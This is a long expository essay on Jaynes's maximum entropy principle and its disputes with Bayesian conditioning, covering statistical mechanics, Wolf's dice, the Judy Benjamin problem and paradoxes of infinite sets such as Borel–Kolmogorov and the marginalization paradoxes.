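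Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská published a different set of axioms in 1990. Their reasoner receives constraints on the probabilities of a finite set of propositions. She must give the same answer to constraints with the same content, ignore information about unrelated propositions, change her answer only slightly when the constraints change slightly, and never give probability zero to something the constraints leave open. Only maximum entropy satisfies these conditions and a few others like them, including one about independence. The condition about zero probabilities rules out least squares in the example of the two machines. Critics of Shore and Johnson can still object to the conditions about unrelated propositions and independence. Paris and Vencovská also assume that the constraints contain everything the reasoner knows, which is rarely true for a doctor or an engineer.

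### Gases and ignorance

Jaynes first proposed the principle for physics. Statistical mechanics explains heat and pressure by the motions of molecules, and its central formula gives the probability that a system at a fixed temperature is in a state i with energy Eᵢ:

pᵢ = e^(−βEᵢ) / Z

where β is inversely proportional to the temperature. J. Willard Gibbs had obtained this formula by minimising the average logarithm of the probability for a given mean energy, but he never clearly explained why. Others tried to derive it from mechanics, by arguing that a system passes through all its possible states in the course of time.

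In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), Jaynes pointed out that maximising entropy with a known mean energy gives Gibbs's formula. The mathematics is the same as for the die, with energy in place of spots and −β in place of λ. Derivatives of log Z then give the energy, the pressure and other measurable quantities. On this view, statistical mechanics is a form of statistical inference, and its rules don't depend on a proof about how molecules move through their states. A second paper that year extended the method to quantum systems and to systems that change with time.

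Many physicists and philosophers find this hard to accept. Gases expanded long before there were people who could be ignorant of their molecules, and the philosopher David Albert has asked how our not knowing the exact positions of particles could help cause milk to dissolve in coffee.

Albert raised this question after Jaynes's death, but one can answer it from Jaynes's account. The probabilities predict the gas's behaviour but do not cause it, so our ignorance makes nothing happen. Experimenters who control only the temperature and volume of a gas get the same pressure every time. The uncontrolled details must therefore make no difference to the pressure, so nearly all the molecular states that fit the controlled quantities must give that same pressure. Maximum entropy finds what nearly all these states have in common. The number of states is enormous, which makes the predictions for a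 gas very sharp, with a typical relative spread of about 10⁻¹², whereas the prediction for one throw of a die is very uncertain.

This answers Albert's question about causes, but only by relying on the physical fact that almost all the states compatible with a few measurements behave alike. The reasoner also has to know which states to count as equal, which physicists learned from mechanics and later from quantum theory. In *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*, van Enk (2014) concludes that statistical mechanics involves more than maximum entropy, since it depends on physical properties that the dice problem lacks.

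### What Wolf's dice taught

In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. As *Wolf’s Dice* notes, some faces came up significantly more often than others. Jaynes analysed the totals for one of the dice:

| Spots | Observed | Equal probabilities | Maximum entropy, two constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,287 |
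| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 2,914 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,851 |

With a fair die, the total for each face would typically lie within about 53 of 3,333. Given only the observed average of 3.598, maximum entropy would make the probabilities rise steadily from about 0.153 for one spot to 0.181 for six, but threes and fours were rarer than ones and twos.

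Jaynes treated the failure as evidence about the die's shape. Makers hollow out the spots, so the face with six spots is the lightest and tends to land on top, which explains why the average was too high. He also supposed that the maker had cut two pairs of faces accurately but left the die slightly too long between the three and the four. Such a die lands on its ends less often, which makes threes and fours less common. He therefore used two constraints, the observed average and the observed shortage of threes and fours. The chi-squared statistic, which measures the misfit between prediction and data, fell from 271 to about 9.4.

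A misfit of 9.4 is still rather large, since chance alone would produce one at least that big about once in 40 times. The remaining errors also have a pattern. Two, three and six all came up a little too often, and a chip at the corner where those faces meet would explain it. Jaynes chose his constraints after seeing the data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, but allowing for two physically plausible defects did remove nearly all of a very large discrepancy.

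Jaynes saw the same pattern in the history of physics. By 1900, Gibbs's method combined with classical mechanics was giving wrong values for the heat capacities of real substances, and the measured entropies were always lower than predicted. This suggested that classical mechanics was missing a physical constraint. Planck, Einstein, Debye and Bohr found that constraint, which is that energies come in discrete levels. Jaynes concluded that the principle is most useful when its predictions fail, because the failure can reveal an unknown constraint.

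He was right that such failures are informative, but they show only that something is missing, and Planck and the others still had to discover what. A defender can also blame every failure on a missing constraint, so no experiment counts against the principle itself. Jaynes pointed out that the ordinary theory of coin tossing is in the same position. If the frequencies come out wrong, people question the assumed independence of the tosses or the assumed chance of heads rather than the rules of probability.

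### Continuous quantities

Shannon's argument applies only to a finite list of cases. For a continuous quantity, the value of the corresponding integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, depends on how one describes the quantity. In the problem of the water and wine, maximising this integral for the ratio of water to wine and then for the inverse ratio gives the same two conflicting answers as before.

Jaynes approached the continuous case as a limit of finite ones. Place n points along the range, more densely in some parts than in others, and let m(x) be their density as a share of the total. A point near x then has probability of about p(x)/(n m(x)). The entropy of the points is log n plus

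H_c = −∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx

The log n is the same for every p, so we can drop it and maximise H_c. A change of variable alters p and m by the same factor, so H_c keeps its value, and the solution becomes

p(x) = m(x) e^(λf(x)) / Z

where f is the quantity whose average is known. If m is flat and someone knows the mean and variance of x, this method gives the bell curve. If x must be positive and only its mean is known, it gives a curve that falls off exponentially.

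The function m(x) is the reference measure, and maximum entropy can't supply it. If a reasoner knows only that x lies in some range, the solution is m(x) itself, so m is the distribution that represents ignorance. Jaynes called the lack of a way to find m the principle's shortcoming, and he developed transformation groups largely to repair it. They work where symmetry determines m. Symmetry doesn't determine m in the water and wine problem, so maximum entropy gives no definite answer there either.

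### When to use it

In the preface to his book, Jaynes explained when to use each of his two main methods. Bayes' theorem needs a model, meaning a set of hypotheses that each assign probabilities to the data, together with priors for them. Early in an investigation, scientists often have no model. If they can list the possible outcomes and know some averages, they can use maximum entropy, which he called "nonspeculative" because it adds no hypotheses about hidden causes. Once they know enough to propose a model, they should switch to Bayes' theorem, which will give better results than maximum entropy if the model is true but probably worse ones if it is false. He expected this switch to happen in two of maximum entropy's best-known applications, the analysis of spectra and the reconstruction of blurred images. It is not always clear which method applies, since an observed average can be treated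 either as a constraint or as data, and the two treatments can disagree.

Neuroscience has many problems of the early kind. In 2025 Christopher Lynn and colleagues published a study of more than a thousand neurons in the mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Each neuron is either active or silent at any moment, so the possible outcomes are easy to specify, but there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and nobody has a full model of the wiring. The researchers built a maximum entropy distribution from how often each neuron was active and how often certain pairs were active together. They had far too little data to use all the pairs, so they searched for the small set that would make the maximum entropy as low as possible, and so remove the most uncertainty. With only about 0.1% of the pairs, their distribution predicted how often large groups of neurons were active at once, even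 though they had not used that information as a constraint.

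## Where maximum entropy and conditioning disagree

The robot now has two ways of responding to information. When it learns that a proposition is true, it conditions on that proposition, and when it learns an average, it maximises entropy. Desideratum IIIa requires the two methods to give the same answer to the same problem.

### Expected values and observed averages

Take a die with three faces, showing one, two and three spots. "The expected number of spots is 2.5" is a constraint, which limits the probabilities the robot may assign. "The last four throws averaged 2.5" is a fact about what happened, and the robot can condition on it. The two can lead to quite different probabilities:

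| What the robot learns | Throw in question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected value is 2.5 (maximum entropy) | Any throw | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Two throws averaged 2.5 | One of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four throws averaged 2.5 | One of the four | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Four throws averaged 2.5 | The next throw | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| The long-run average is 2.5 | Any throw | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

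In the middle three rows, the robot starts by giving every sequence of throws the same probability. Two throws that average 2.5 must be a two and a three, so neither can be a one. In the last row, it starts by treating every possible bias of the die as equally probable.

As the number of throws grows, the probabilities for one of the observed throws approach those in the first row. Jaynes appealed to this agreement in a 1979 paper, in a passage that *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Foley and Scharfenaker, 2024) quotes at length. But the agreement holds only for throws that went into the average, and only if all sequences were equally probable beforehand. As with the sunrises, a robot with that prior learns nothing about later throws. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* raises this objection. The prior in the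 last row allows learning, but it disagrees with maximum entropy even when the average comes from an unlimited number of throws.

Like Uffink, the physicist Caticha warns in *Entropic Inference* (2012) against simply substituting an observed average for an expected value. Someone with a list of throws can also calculate the average of their squares or cubes, and the list does not show which average to use as the constraint. If there is another reason to think the number of spots is the relevant quantity, he recommends treating the exponential formula as a model with an unknown λ and estimating λ from the throws by Bayes' theorem. This gives nearly the same answer as Jaynes's method in a large sample, but in a small one the prior for λ can move the expected value well away from the observed average. Van Enk also solves Jaynes's dice problem in two other ways, by maximum entropy and by Bayesian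 updating. Both solutions come with error bars, which Jaynes's lacks.

### Friedman and Shimony's argument

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what would happen if the robot treated "the expected value is r" as a proposition that it might learn. The three-faced die gives the simplest version of their argument. With no information about the die, the robot gives each face 1/3. If it learns r, maximum entropy makes the probabilities of the faces proportional to 1, x and x², where x depends on r. Therefore

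P(two spots|r) = x / (1 + x + x²) = 1 / (x + 1 + 1/x)

Since x + 1/x is at least 2, this probability is at most 1/3, and equals 1/3 only when x = 1 and r = 2. By the rules of probability, the robot's present probability for two spots must be the average of the probabilities it might have after learning r, weighted by the probability it gives each value of r. That average is less than 1/3 if the robot gives any weight to values other than 2. So a robot that supposedly knows nothing about the die must already be certain that r is 2.

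A bookmaker could exploit a robot that is not certain of this. Suppose a friend is about to announce the expected value, and the robot knows that the value won't be 2. The robot will still pay 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the die shows two spots. After the announcement, it will sell the ticket for less, whatever the friend says. If the announced value is 2.5, the robot will accept 27 cents.

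The original proof required one case whose value equals the average of all the values. An ordinary die has no such case, since no face has 3.5 spots. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) removed this restriction. Let g(y) be the average of e^(λy)/Z over the values of λ that the robot considers possible. For the robot to be consistent, g(y) must equal 1/6 at each of y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. But g is an average of exponential curves, so unless λ is certain to be zero, it bends upwards everywhere and can equal 1/6 at no more than two points. The robot must therefore be certain that λ is zero, which means that the expected value is 3.5.

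In physics, λ = 0 corresponds to infinite temperature. A robot that knew only the possible energies of a gas would have to be certain that the gas was infinitely hot. Shimony returned to this version of the argument in 1985, in *The status of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*.

### Replies from Jaynes and his defenders

The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion as reasonable. He argued that if the robot's information does not link one throw to another, the robot should be certain that the long-run average will be 3.5, although it may turn out to be wrong because its information was incomplete. Shimony asked him to consider the die's centre of mass. If it lies away from the middle, some faces will come up more often than others. To be certain of 3.5, the robot would have to give probability zero to nearly every position the centre of mass could have inside the die, even though it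 knows nothing about how the die is weighted.

Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no problem, arguing that "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to favour any face" express the same thing and so should lead to the same probabilities. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that the first is positive information about the die and the second is an absence of information. They have the same content only for someone who already accepts maximum entropy. He added that the real problem is the one-sided revision. If new information has some chance of lowering a probability and no chance of raising it, the probability was too high to begin with.

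Jaynes rejected the starting point of Friedman and Shimony's argument. In the 1979 paper he wrote that a constraint on an expected value is "not a statement about any event in S or any other space", where S is the set of possible outcomes. On this view, "the expected value is 2.5" has no prior probability and the robot cannot condition on it, so Friedman and Shimony could not validly average over it. In *Some random observations* (1985), he blamed conventional training in statistics for the difficulties in the literature and predicted that these difficulties would disappear by themselves.

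Jaynes's reply blocks the derivation, but the robot still has to get the constraint from somewhere. If a friend supplies it, "my friend announced 2.5" is an ordinary proposition, and the robot can consider beforehand how probable each announcement is. The argument and the bookmaker's scheme then both apply again. Jaynes could avoid this by using maximum entropy only to set up a problem, before the robot has any probabilities to revise. That would suit most of his work on gases, but maximum entropy would no longer be a rule for learning.

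Caticha instead points out that a robot which averages over an unknown r already assumes that the number of spots is the quantity that matters. If we gave the faces the values 2, 3 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the same procedure would make the first face less probable than the others, because it would have the middle value. Averaging over r therefore does not represent complete ignorance, and there is no reason it should give 1/3 for each face.

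This is a good diagnosis of the original paradox, but it doesn't help the robot waiting for its friend's announcement. Caticha also advises maximising entropy when someone knows an expected value but not whether it is relevant. A robot that follows this advice can still foresee that its probability for two spots will fall.

### Judy Benjamin

Much of the later dispute concerns a more general rule for a robot that already has probabilities p. When the robot receives a constraint, it considers the distributions q that satisfy it and adopts the one with the smallest relative entropy to p, Σ q log(q/p). If p is uniform, this maximises entropy.

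Van Fraassen tested the rule in 1981 with a story based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during war games. She gives probability 1/2 to being in Blue territory and 1/4 to each of two areas in Red territory, the enemy's headquarters area and its second company area. Before her radio goes dead, her own headquarters tells her that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the enemy's headquarters area.

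Most people think her probability for Blue should stay at 1/2, because she has heard nothing about Blue. The two Red areas would then have probabilities of 3/8 and 1/8. Minimising relative entropy instead gives about 0.533 for Blue, 0.350 for the Red headquarters area and 0.117 for the other Red area.

We can see why by writing r for her new probability of being in Red. The relative entropy then has two parts:

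(1 − r) log[(1 − r)/0.5] + r log(r/0.5) + 0.131 r

The first two terms measure the shift between Blue and Red. The last term measures the change within Red, where 0.131 is the relative entropy of a 3 to 1 split from an even one. This term decreases as r decreases, so the rule shifts some probability to Blue. The sum is smallest when the odds of Red to Blue are e^(−0.131), or about 0.877.

Grove and Halpern (2013) point out in *Probability Update*, first presented in 1997, that the probability of Blue rises for any odds except 1 to 1. If Judy knew she was about to hear a message giving uneven odds, she could raise her probability for Blue before the radio came on. Friedman objected to the same pattern in the three-faced die. Van Fraassen joked that Judy might be indulging in wishful thinking, since the enemy's headquarters is a dangerous place to be.

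Seidenfeld proved in 1986 that, under very weak assumptions, the rule cannot be justified as a shortcut for conditioning on the message itself. No matter which messages Judy thinks she might have received, or what probabilities she gives them, conditioning will not reproduce the answers that relative entropy gives for messages of this kind.

Some people accept 0.533 all the same. Van Fraassen himself later endorsed the rule as one of a family of acceptable ones, persuaded by a point about extreme odds that he credited to Peter Williams. If headquarters tells Judy that she is certain to be in the headquarters area if she is in Red, it seems to have ruled out the second company area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally probable quarters, two of them Blue, so Blue has probability 2/3. Someone who keeps Blue at 1/2 for all other odds must jump to 2/3 when the odds become a certainty. Under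 relative entropy, the probability of Blue rises smoothly from 0.533 at 3 to 1 to about 0.654 at 99 to 1 and 2/3 at the limit. The philosopher Stefan Lukits also defended the rule's answer in 2014, arguing that its opponents assume without justification that the message is independent of Blue.

### How the message came about

The appeal to extreme odds depends on what else headquarters might have said. Suppose it checks only whether Judy is in the second company area of Red and reports that she isn't. It would send this report if she were anywhere else, so Blue rises to 2/3. Now suppose that headquarters always names one Red area that she is not in, and chooses at random if she is in Blue. It would then exclude the second company area with probability 1/2 if she were in Blue, and with probability 1 if she were in the Red headquarters area. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of Blue is

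(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1) = 1/2

So even when the message definitely excludes an area, Blue can stay where it was.

Grove and Halpern treat the original message similarly. They take it as a true report of what headquarters believes and have Judy condition on it. Before the message, she has a uniform prior over the ways headquarters might divide its probability among the four quarters of the map. Under this prior, headquarters' probability for Blue is independent of the odds it gives within Red, so learning those odds leaves Judy's probability for Blue at 1/2, whatever the odds are. This result agrees with most people's intuition, but Grove and Halpern acknowledge that it depends on their assumptions. A different prior over headquarters' opinions, or a different list of messages it might have sent, could change the answer.

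Grünwald and Halpern generalised this approach in *Updating Probabilities* (2003). In one of their examples, two of three prisoners will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. If *a* conditions only on the fact that the named man will die, his own probability of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. This can't be right, because he could have reached 1/2 without asking. If the jailer chooses at random when both of the others will die, the probability stays at 2/3. If the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he can, then hearing "*c*" means that *b* is safe and *a* will certainly be executed.

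Someone can safely condition on the content of a message, ignoring how it came about, only when the message was equally likely in every case it leaves open. Grünwald and Halpern show that this known condition often fails. Their result for relative entropy is worse. They prove that when a message gives the probabilities of two overlapping events, such as 0.8 for rain and 0.7 for wind, minimising relative entropy agrees with conditioning on the message only in essentially trivial cases.

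Their approach removes the conflict by always conditioning, but it offers no general recipe. Judy would need to know what headquarters might have said in every situation and how probable each message was. Grünwald and Halpern concede that she would hardly have thought about this before the message arrived, and that the list of possible messages may be unmanageably long. But if she has no idea how the message came about, a formula that gives her 0.533 does not supply that knowledge.

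### Conditioning as a special case

Caticha and his student Adom Giffin argue that the two methods cannot conflict because one contains the other. Giffin's *Maximum Entropy* gives the derivation, which Williams had first obtained in 1980. Let x be the data and θ the quantity of interest, and let p(x, θ) be the robot's joint distribution before it sees the data. The relative entropy of a new joint distribution has two parts. One measures the change in the probabilities of x, and the other measures the average change in the probabilities of θ given x. When the robot observes a particular value x′, the constraint is that x′ now has probability 1. This fixes the first part. The robot can make the second part zero by leaving its probabilities for θ given x′ alone, so

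P_new(θ) = P_old(θ|x′)

This is conditioning. If the observation only changes the probabilities of the possible values of x, the same argument gives Jeffrey's rule. Minimising relative entropy therefore gives the correct result for the cloth seen by candlelight, whereas minimising squared distance did not.

The derivation is sound and lets the robot use data and constraints together, but it does not resolve the disagreement about Judy Benjamin. She can treat the message as a constraint on her probabilities, which gives 0.533 for Blue. Or she can include the possible messages in her joint distribution and treat the one she heard as data, which gives 1/2 on Grove and Halpern's assumptions. Both apply the same rule, so someone still has to decide whether the message is a constraint or data.

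The order of constraints can matter too. Suppose the robot knows that the expected number of spots on an ordinary die is 3.5, and then learns that the throw came up odd. If it handles these in turn, it gives one, three and five a probability of 1/3 each, and the expected value falls to 3. If it imposes both at once, the probabilities are 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. *Maximum Entropy* treats these as different problems and discusses when each procedure is right. Handling the constraints in turn is right if 3.5 was only the robot's expectation before the throw. Imposing both at once would be right if the person who gave the figure already knew that the throw was odd. Caticha and Giffin thus keep a single rule but accept that it cannot be applied mechanically.

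### Keeping one method and giving up the other

Foley and Scharfenaker treat Bayes' theorem as fundamental. Their prior gives each frequency distribution q that might describe a system a density proportional to e^H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of q. A constraint lowers the density of distributions that depart from it, by an amount that depends on a chosen tolerance. Data then enter through the likelihood. If the constrained prior has a sharp peak, nearly all of its weight lies close to the maximum entropy distribution, so Jaynes's method is a good approximation.

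The entropy term alone does not produce the peak. For the three-faced die, e^H gives perfectly even frequencies only three times the density of frequencies in which one face always comes up. Foley and Scharfenaker expect a sharp peak when the system is close to statistical equilibrium, as a gas often is, but expecting one for a die requires a separate reason. On their account, maximum entropy is one choice of prior among others rather than an independent principle.

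The philosopher Jon Williamson makes the opposite choice. His version of objective Bayesianism requires degrees of belief to be probabilities, to fit the evidence, including evidence about physical chances, and otherwise to be as noncommittal as possible, which he interprets as having maximum entropy. When the evidence changes, a person starts again and maximises entropy subject to all of it. This often gives the same result as conditioning, and where it doesn't, Williamson gives up conditioning. *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson 2024) defends the maximum entropy principle again and extends it to languages with quantifiers.

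Williamson's approach solves a problem that conditioning creates for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy makes every sequence of days with and without a sunrise equally probable, so a reasoner who then only conditions never learns from past sunrises. After 10,000 sunrises, Williamson's reasoner instead estimates the chance of another from the record, and her degree of belief must fit that estimate. If the estimate is a range from 0.9997 to 1, she chooses 0.9997, the value closest to 1/2.

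But to find such a range, Williamson relies on frequentist confidence intervals, which Jaynes wanted Bayesian methods to replace. He also has to reject the arguments for conditioning. Before the first sunrise, his reasoner's probability for another sunrise given 10,000 in a row is 1/2, but she already plans to move to 0.9997. Lewis's bookmaker could exploit that difference, and according to Greaves and Wallace's argument, she should expect, given her present credences, to do better by staying at 1/2. Williamson can answer that her first credences only expressed a lack of evidence and should not determine how she responds to later evidence. That is reasonable, but he still has to explain why she should rely on the same credences for decisions she makes today.

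## Infinite sets and their paradoxes

Jaynes derived his rules for finite sets of propositions, but scientists often reason about infinitely many possibilities, such as every value a length could have. For years he tried to extend Cox's proofs to infinite sets directly. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of his book, he gave this up and adopted what he called the finite-sets policy. One does the calculation for a finite number of cases, then lets that number grow and sees how the result changes. One must also state how the number grows, because the result can depend on how it grows.

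Jaynes illustrated this by asking how probable it is that an integer is even. Among the integers from 1 to N, about half are even, so the probability approaches 1/2 as N grows. But we could also list the integers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every integer still appears once, yet the share of even numbers now approaches 1/3. Other orders give any answer between 0 and 1. In Jaynes's view, the question has no answer until someone specifies the sequence of finite sets that grows to include all the integers.

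### A fair lottery with endless tickets

Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every positive integer, and all tickets are equally likely to win. Some ticket is certain to win, but the probability of each ticket must be zero, since any larger probability would add up to more than 1 over enough tickets.

Whether such a lottery is possible depends on how far the addition rule extends. Finite additivity, which follows from the sum and product rules, covers any finite number of propositions that exclude one another. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite list of them. It rules out the fair lottery, because the probability that some ticket wins would be 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. De Finetti rejected countable additivity, but the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov included it in the axioms he published in 1933, which are now standard.

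De Finetti objected that countable additivity forbids a reasonable opinion about an infinite lottery. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts, it would force him to give some finite set of tickets a total probability of at least 99%, even if he had no reason to favour them. Savage agreed that he knew of no argument for the requirement, and Kolmogorov admitted that it was "almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning". The betting argument supports countable additivity only if people must accept infinitely many bets at once. Someone who gives each ticket probability zero would promise to pay $1 if that ticket wins and ask nothing in return. If she makes this promise for every ticket, she is certain to lose $1, but no finite number of such promises guarantees a loss.

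De Finetti also disliked how mathematicians preserved countable additivity. In some natural cases, they can't give every set of points on a continuous range a probability without breaking the axiom, so they leave some sets without a probability. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012) describes his exchange with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, in which de Finetti maintained that there was no need to restrict which events can have probabilities.

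Jaynes thought the names "finite additivity" and "countable additivity" obscured the real question, which was whether infinitely many zeros can add up to one. He answered no, and was surprised to find that he agreed with Kolmogorov on nearly all technical points. Their theories otherwise differ a good deal. Kolmogorov assigned probabilities to sets, while Jaynes assigned them to propositions, and Kolmogorov offered no principles for turning information into probabilities. Jaynes claimed that his desiderata yield all of Kolmogorov's axioms "for all practical purposes". This overstates the case for countable additivity, because Cox's argument establishes only finite additivity. Jaynes obtained countable additivity by refusing to take limits in which it fails.

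The fair lottery is one of those limits. With N tickets, each has probability 1/N of winning, which shrinks to zero as N grows, while the probability that some ticket wins stays at 1. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) uses this as its simple example of a violation of countable additivity. Jaynes could accept each limit as the answer to a separate question, but he would reject combining them into a probability distribution and reasoning from it.

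### Certain whatever you see

His refusal is easier to understand if you imagine that you and a friend each draw a ticket from a fair lottery of this kind. The probability that your friend's number is higher than yours can't exceed 1/2, because yours is just as likely to be higher. Now you look at your ticket and see 8,000,000. Only finitely many numbers are that low, so the probability that your friend has one of them is zero, and you become certain that your friend's number is higher. You would have been just as certain whatever number you saw.

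De Finetti called this failure nonconglomerability, meaning that your present probability lies outside the range of the probabilities you could have after looking. A bookmaker could exploit it by paying you 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if your friend's number is higher, then selling it back to you for 99 cents once you have looked.

Jaynes analysed the same example as a rectangular array of points. Suppose both lotteries have 1,000 tickets. If you see that your number is 10, your friend has a 0.99 chance of having the higher number, and if yours is 990, your friend has a 0.01 chance. The average over all the numbers you might see is 0.4995, which is also the probability before you look. That probability would be about 3/4 if your lottery had half as many tickets as your friend's, and about 1/4 if it had twice as many. The answer depends on the ratio of the two sizes, which is undefined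 if we start with two infinite lotteries.

Jaynes was right that a weighted average over finitely many cases can't behave like this. De Finetti could reply that this applies only to finite lotteries. But anyone who finds nonconglomerability unacceptable has a better argument for countable additivity than the one Jaynes gave. *What is the plausibility of probability?* cites a proof that, for real-valued probabilities, conglomerability entails countable additivity.

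### A great circle on a sphere

When a quantity varies continuously, each exact value usually has probability zero. The product rule then can't supply a probability conditional on that value, because it would require dividing zero by zero. The French mathematician Émile Borel and Kolmogorov both discussed the problems this can cause.

Suppose a meteorite is equally likely to land anywhere on a perfectly round Earth. The robot learns that the meteorite landed on the great circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and the opposite meridian. How probable is it that it landed within 30 degrees of the equator? Those latitudes make up a third of the circle's length, which suggests 1/3. But they contain half of the Earth's surface, and the meteorite's latitude is independent of its longitude, which suggests 1/2.

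Jaynes replaced the circle with thin regions that have positive probability. If the region is a strip of constant width, such as every point within a mile of the circle, the probability is 1/3 and stays there as the strip narrows. If the region is instead every point whose longitude lies within a small angle of either meridian, it forms thin slices like those of an orange, widest at the equator and shrinking to nothing at the poles. The density along the circle is then proportional to the cosine of the latitude, and the probability is 1/2. Jaynes concluded that "great circle" is ambiguous until someone specifies the limit. He had seen competent probabilists argue at professional meetings about which answer was correct.

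Kolmogorov's solution was to condition on a quantity that has a value wherever the meteorite lands, never on an isolated event of probability zero. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, explain that this produces a family of distributions, one for each value of the quantity, which together must average to the original distribution. Conditioning on longitude gives 1/2, and conditioning on distance from the circle gives 1/3. They were answering Mosegaard and Curtis, who had used the paradox in a 2024 preprint to argue that Bayes' theorem fails for continuous quantities.

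The two diagnoses agree in practice, because choosing a quantity also chooses the thin regions, which are those where the quantity is close to its observed value. Jaynes's version has the advantage that it draws attention to how someone obtained the information. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Borel had similarly asked for a description of the measurement realistic enough to divide the sphere into regions of positive probability. An observer who reads a longitude from an instrument that rounds to the nearest minute of arc has learned that the meteorite fell in a slice, so 1/2 is the right probability.

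Some authors want a single answer that doesn't depend on the measurement. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, base their answer on the geometry of the space, which here gives 1/3. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) adds maximum entropy as the deciding criterion. Such a convention may help when nobody has described a measurement, but 1/3 would be the wrong answer for the observer with the longitude reading.

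### Two Bayesians and two lamps

A prior is improper if its total is infinite. A flat density over every possible location is improper, and so is the 1/σ density that Jaynes derived for scales. Both are continuous versions of the fair lottery, yet for many years he put them directly into Bayes' theorem, which often produces a proper posterior from them. He later admitted that he had only been "lucky in our choice of problems". *Marginalization paradoxes in Bayesian and structural inference* (Dawid, Stone and Zidek, 1973) brought the difficulty with improper priors to wide attention.

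We can adapt an example that Stone and Dawid had published a year earlier. On average, a new kind of lamp lasts either as long as the old kind or four times as long, each with prior probability 1/2. Lifetimes are exponentially distributed. An engineer tests one lamp of each kind, and the new one lasts twice as long. Let θ be the ratio of the average lifetimes (1 or 4) and z the ratio of the observed lifetimes (2).

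Ben hears only that z is 2. The probability density of z is θ/(θ + z)², whatever the actual lifetimes are. At z = 2, this is 1/9 whether θ is 1 or 4, so Ben's probability that the lamps are equally good stays at 1/2.

Ann knows both lifetimes, so she also needs a prior for the failure rate φ of the new lamps. She gives every positive rate the same density. If the old lamp lasted x hours, the likelihood is θφ²e^(−φx(θ + z)), and integrating over φ gives

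2θ / [x³(θ + z)³]

The factor 2/x³ is the same for both values of θ, so it cancels. That leaves 1/27 against 4/216, so Ann's probability that the lamps are equally good is 2/3.

Ann's answer depends only on the ratio of the lifetimes, but Ben knows that ratio and gets a different answer. No prior for θ would make him agree with her for every ratio. Dawid, Stone and Zidek blamed the improper prior, because they had proved that if Ann's prior were proper and her answer depended only on the ratio, she and Ben would have to agree.

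Jaynes replied that Ann and Ben have different information, because Ann has a prior for φ and Ben doesn't. The example partly supports him. If the lamps are equally good, the observed lifetimes suggest a failure rate twice as high as they would if the new kind lasts four times as long. Ann's flat prior favours high rates more than a prior of 1/φ does, which gives her odds of 2 to 1. With 1/φ she would have agreed with Ben. Jaynes showed that the same prior produces agreement whenever the unwanted parameter sets the scale of the data, and took this as a new definition of complete ignorance. He was also right that a proper prior would normally make Ann's answer depend on the actual lifetimes, so that Ben could no longer ignore them, but this does not refute the proof, which concerns only cases where her answer depends on the ratio alone.

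This treatment failed for one of the 1973 examples, about the ratio of a mean to a standard deviation, because the two Bayesians disagreed even with the usual ignorance prior. Jaynes answered that merely knowing a second parameter exists is information. That reply is hard to accept, since it could be used to excuse any disagreement of this kind.

Stone, Dawid and Zidek, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, later regretted the word "paradox", which suggests a contradiction that disappears on closer inspection. They preferred "inconsistency". To see whether Ann's answer approximates what a proper prior would give, they replaced her flat prior with the density λe^(−λφ), which becomes flatter as λ shrinks. Suppose λ is one hour and the new lamp lasts twice as long as the old one. Ann's probability that the lamps are equally good is then 0.32 if the old lamp lasted six minutes,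 0.57 if it lasted an hour and 0.66 if it lasted ten hours. Averaged over the lifetimes she could see with that ratio, her probability is 1/2, the same as Ben's.

If λ shrinks while the lifetimes stay fixed, her probability approaches 2/3. But a smaller λ also makes her expect proportionally shorter lifetimes, and for the lifetimes she expects, her answers vary as much as before. So 2/3 is a good approximation only for data that her prior made improbable.

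Stone and colleagues offered to bet against anyone who used Ann's answer. If a fair coin decides whether the lamps are equally good, they will be equally good in half of the cases where the ratio is 2, whatever the failure rate. Ann would pay 67 cents for a $1 ticket worth 50 cents on average. Her information about φ can't justify that price, because real information about failure rates would make equally good lamps more probable for some lifetimes and less probable for others, whereas Ann arrives at 2/3 whatever lifetimes she sees. This is another case of nonconglomerability, which Jaynes said could not come from correct use of his rules.

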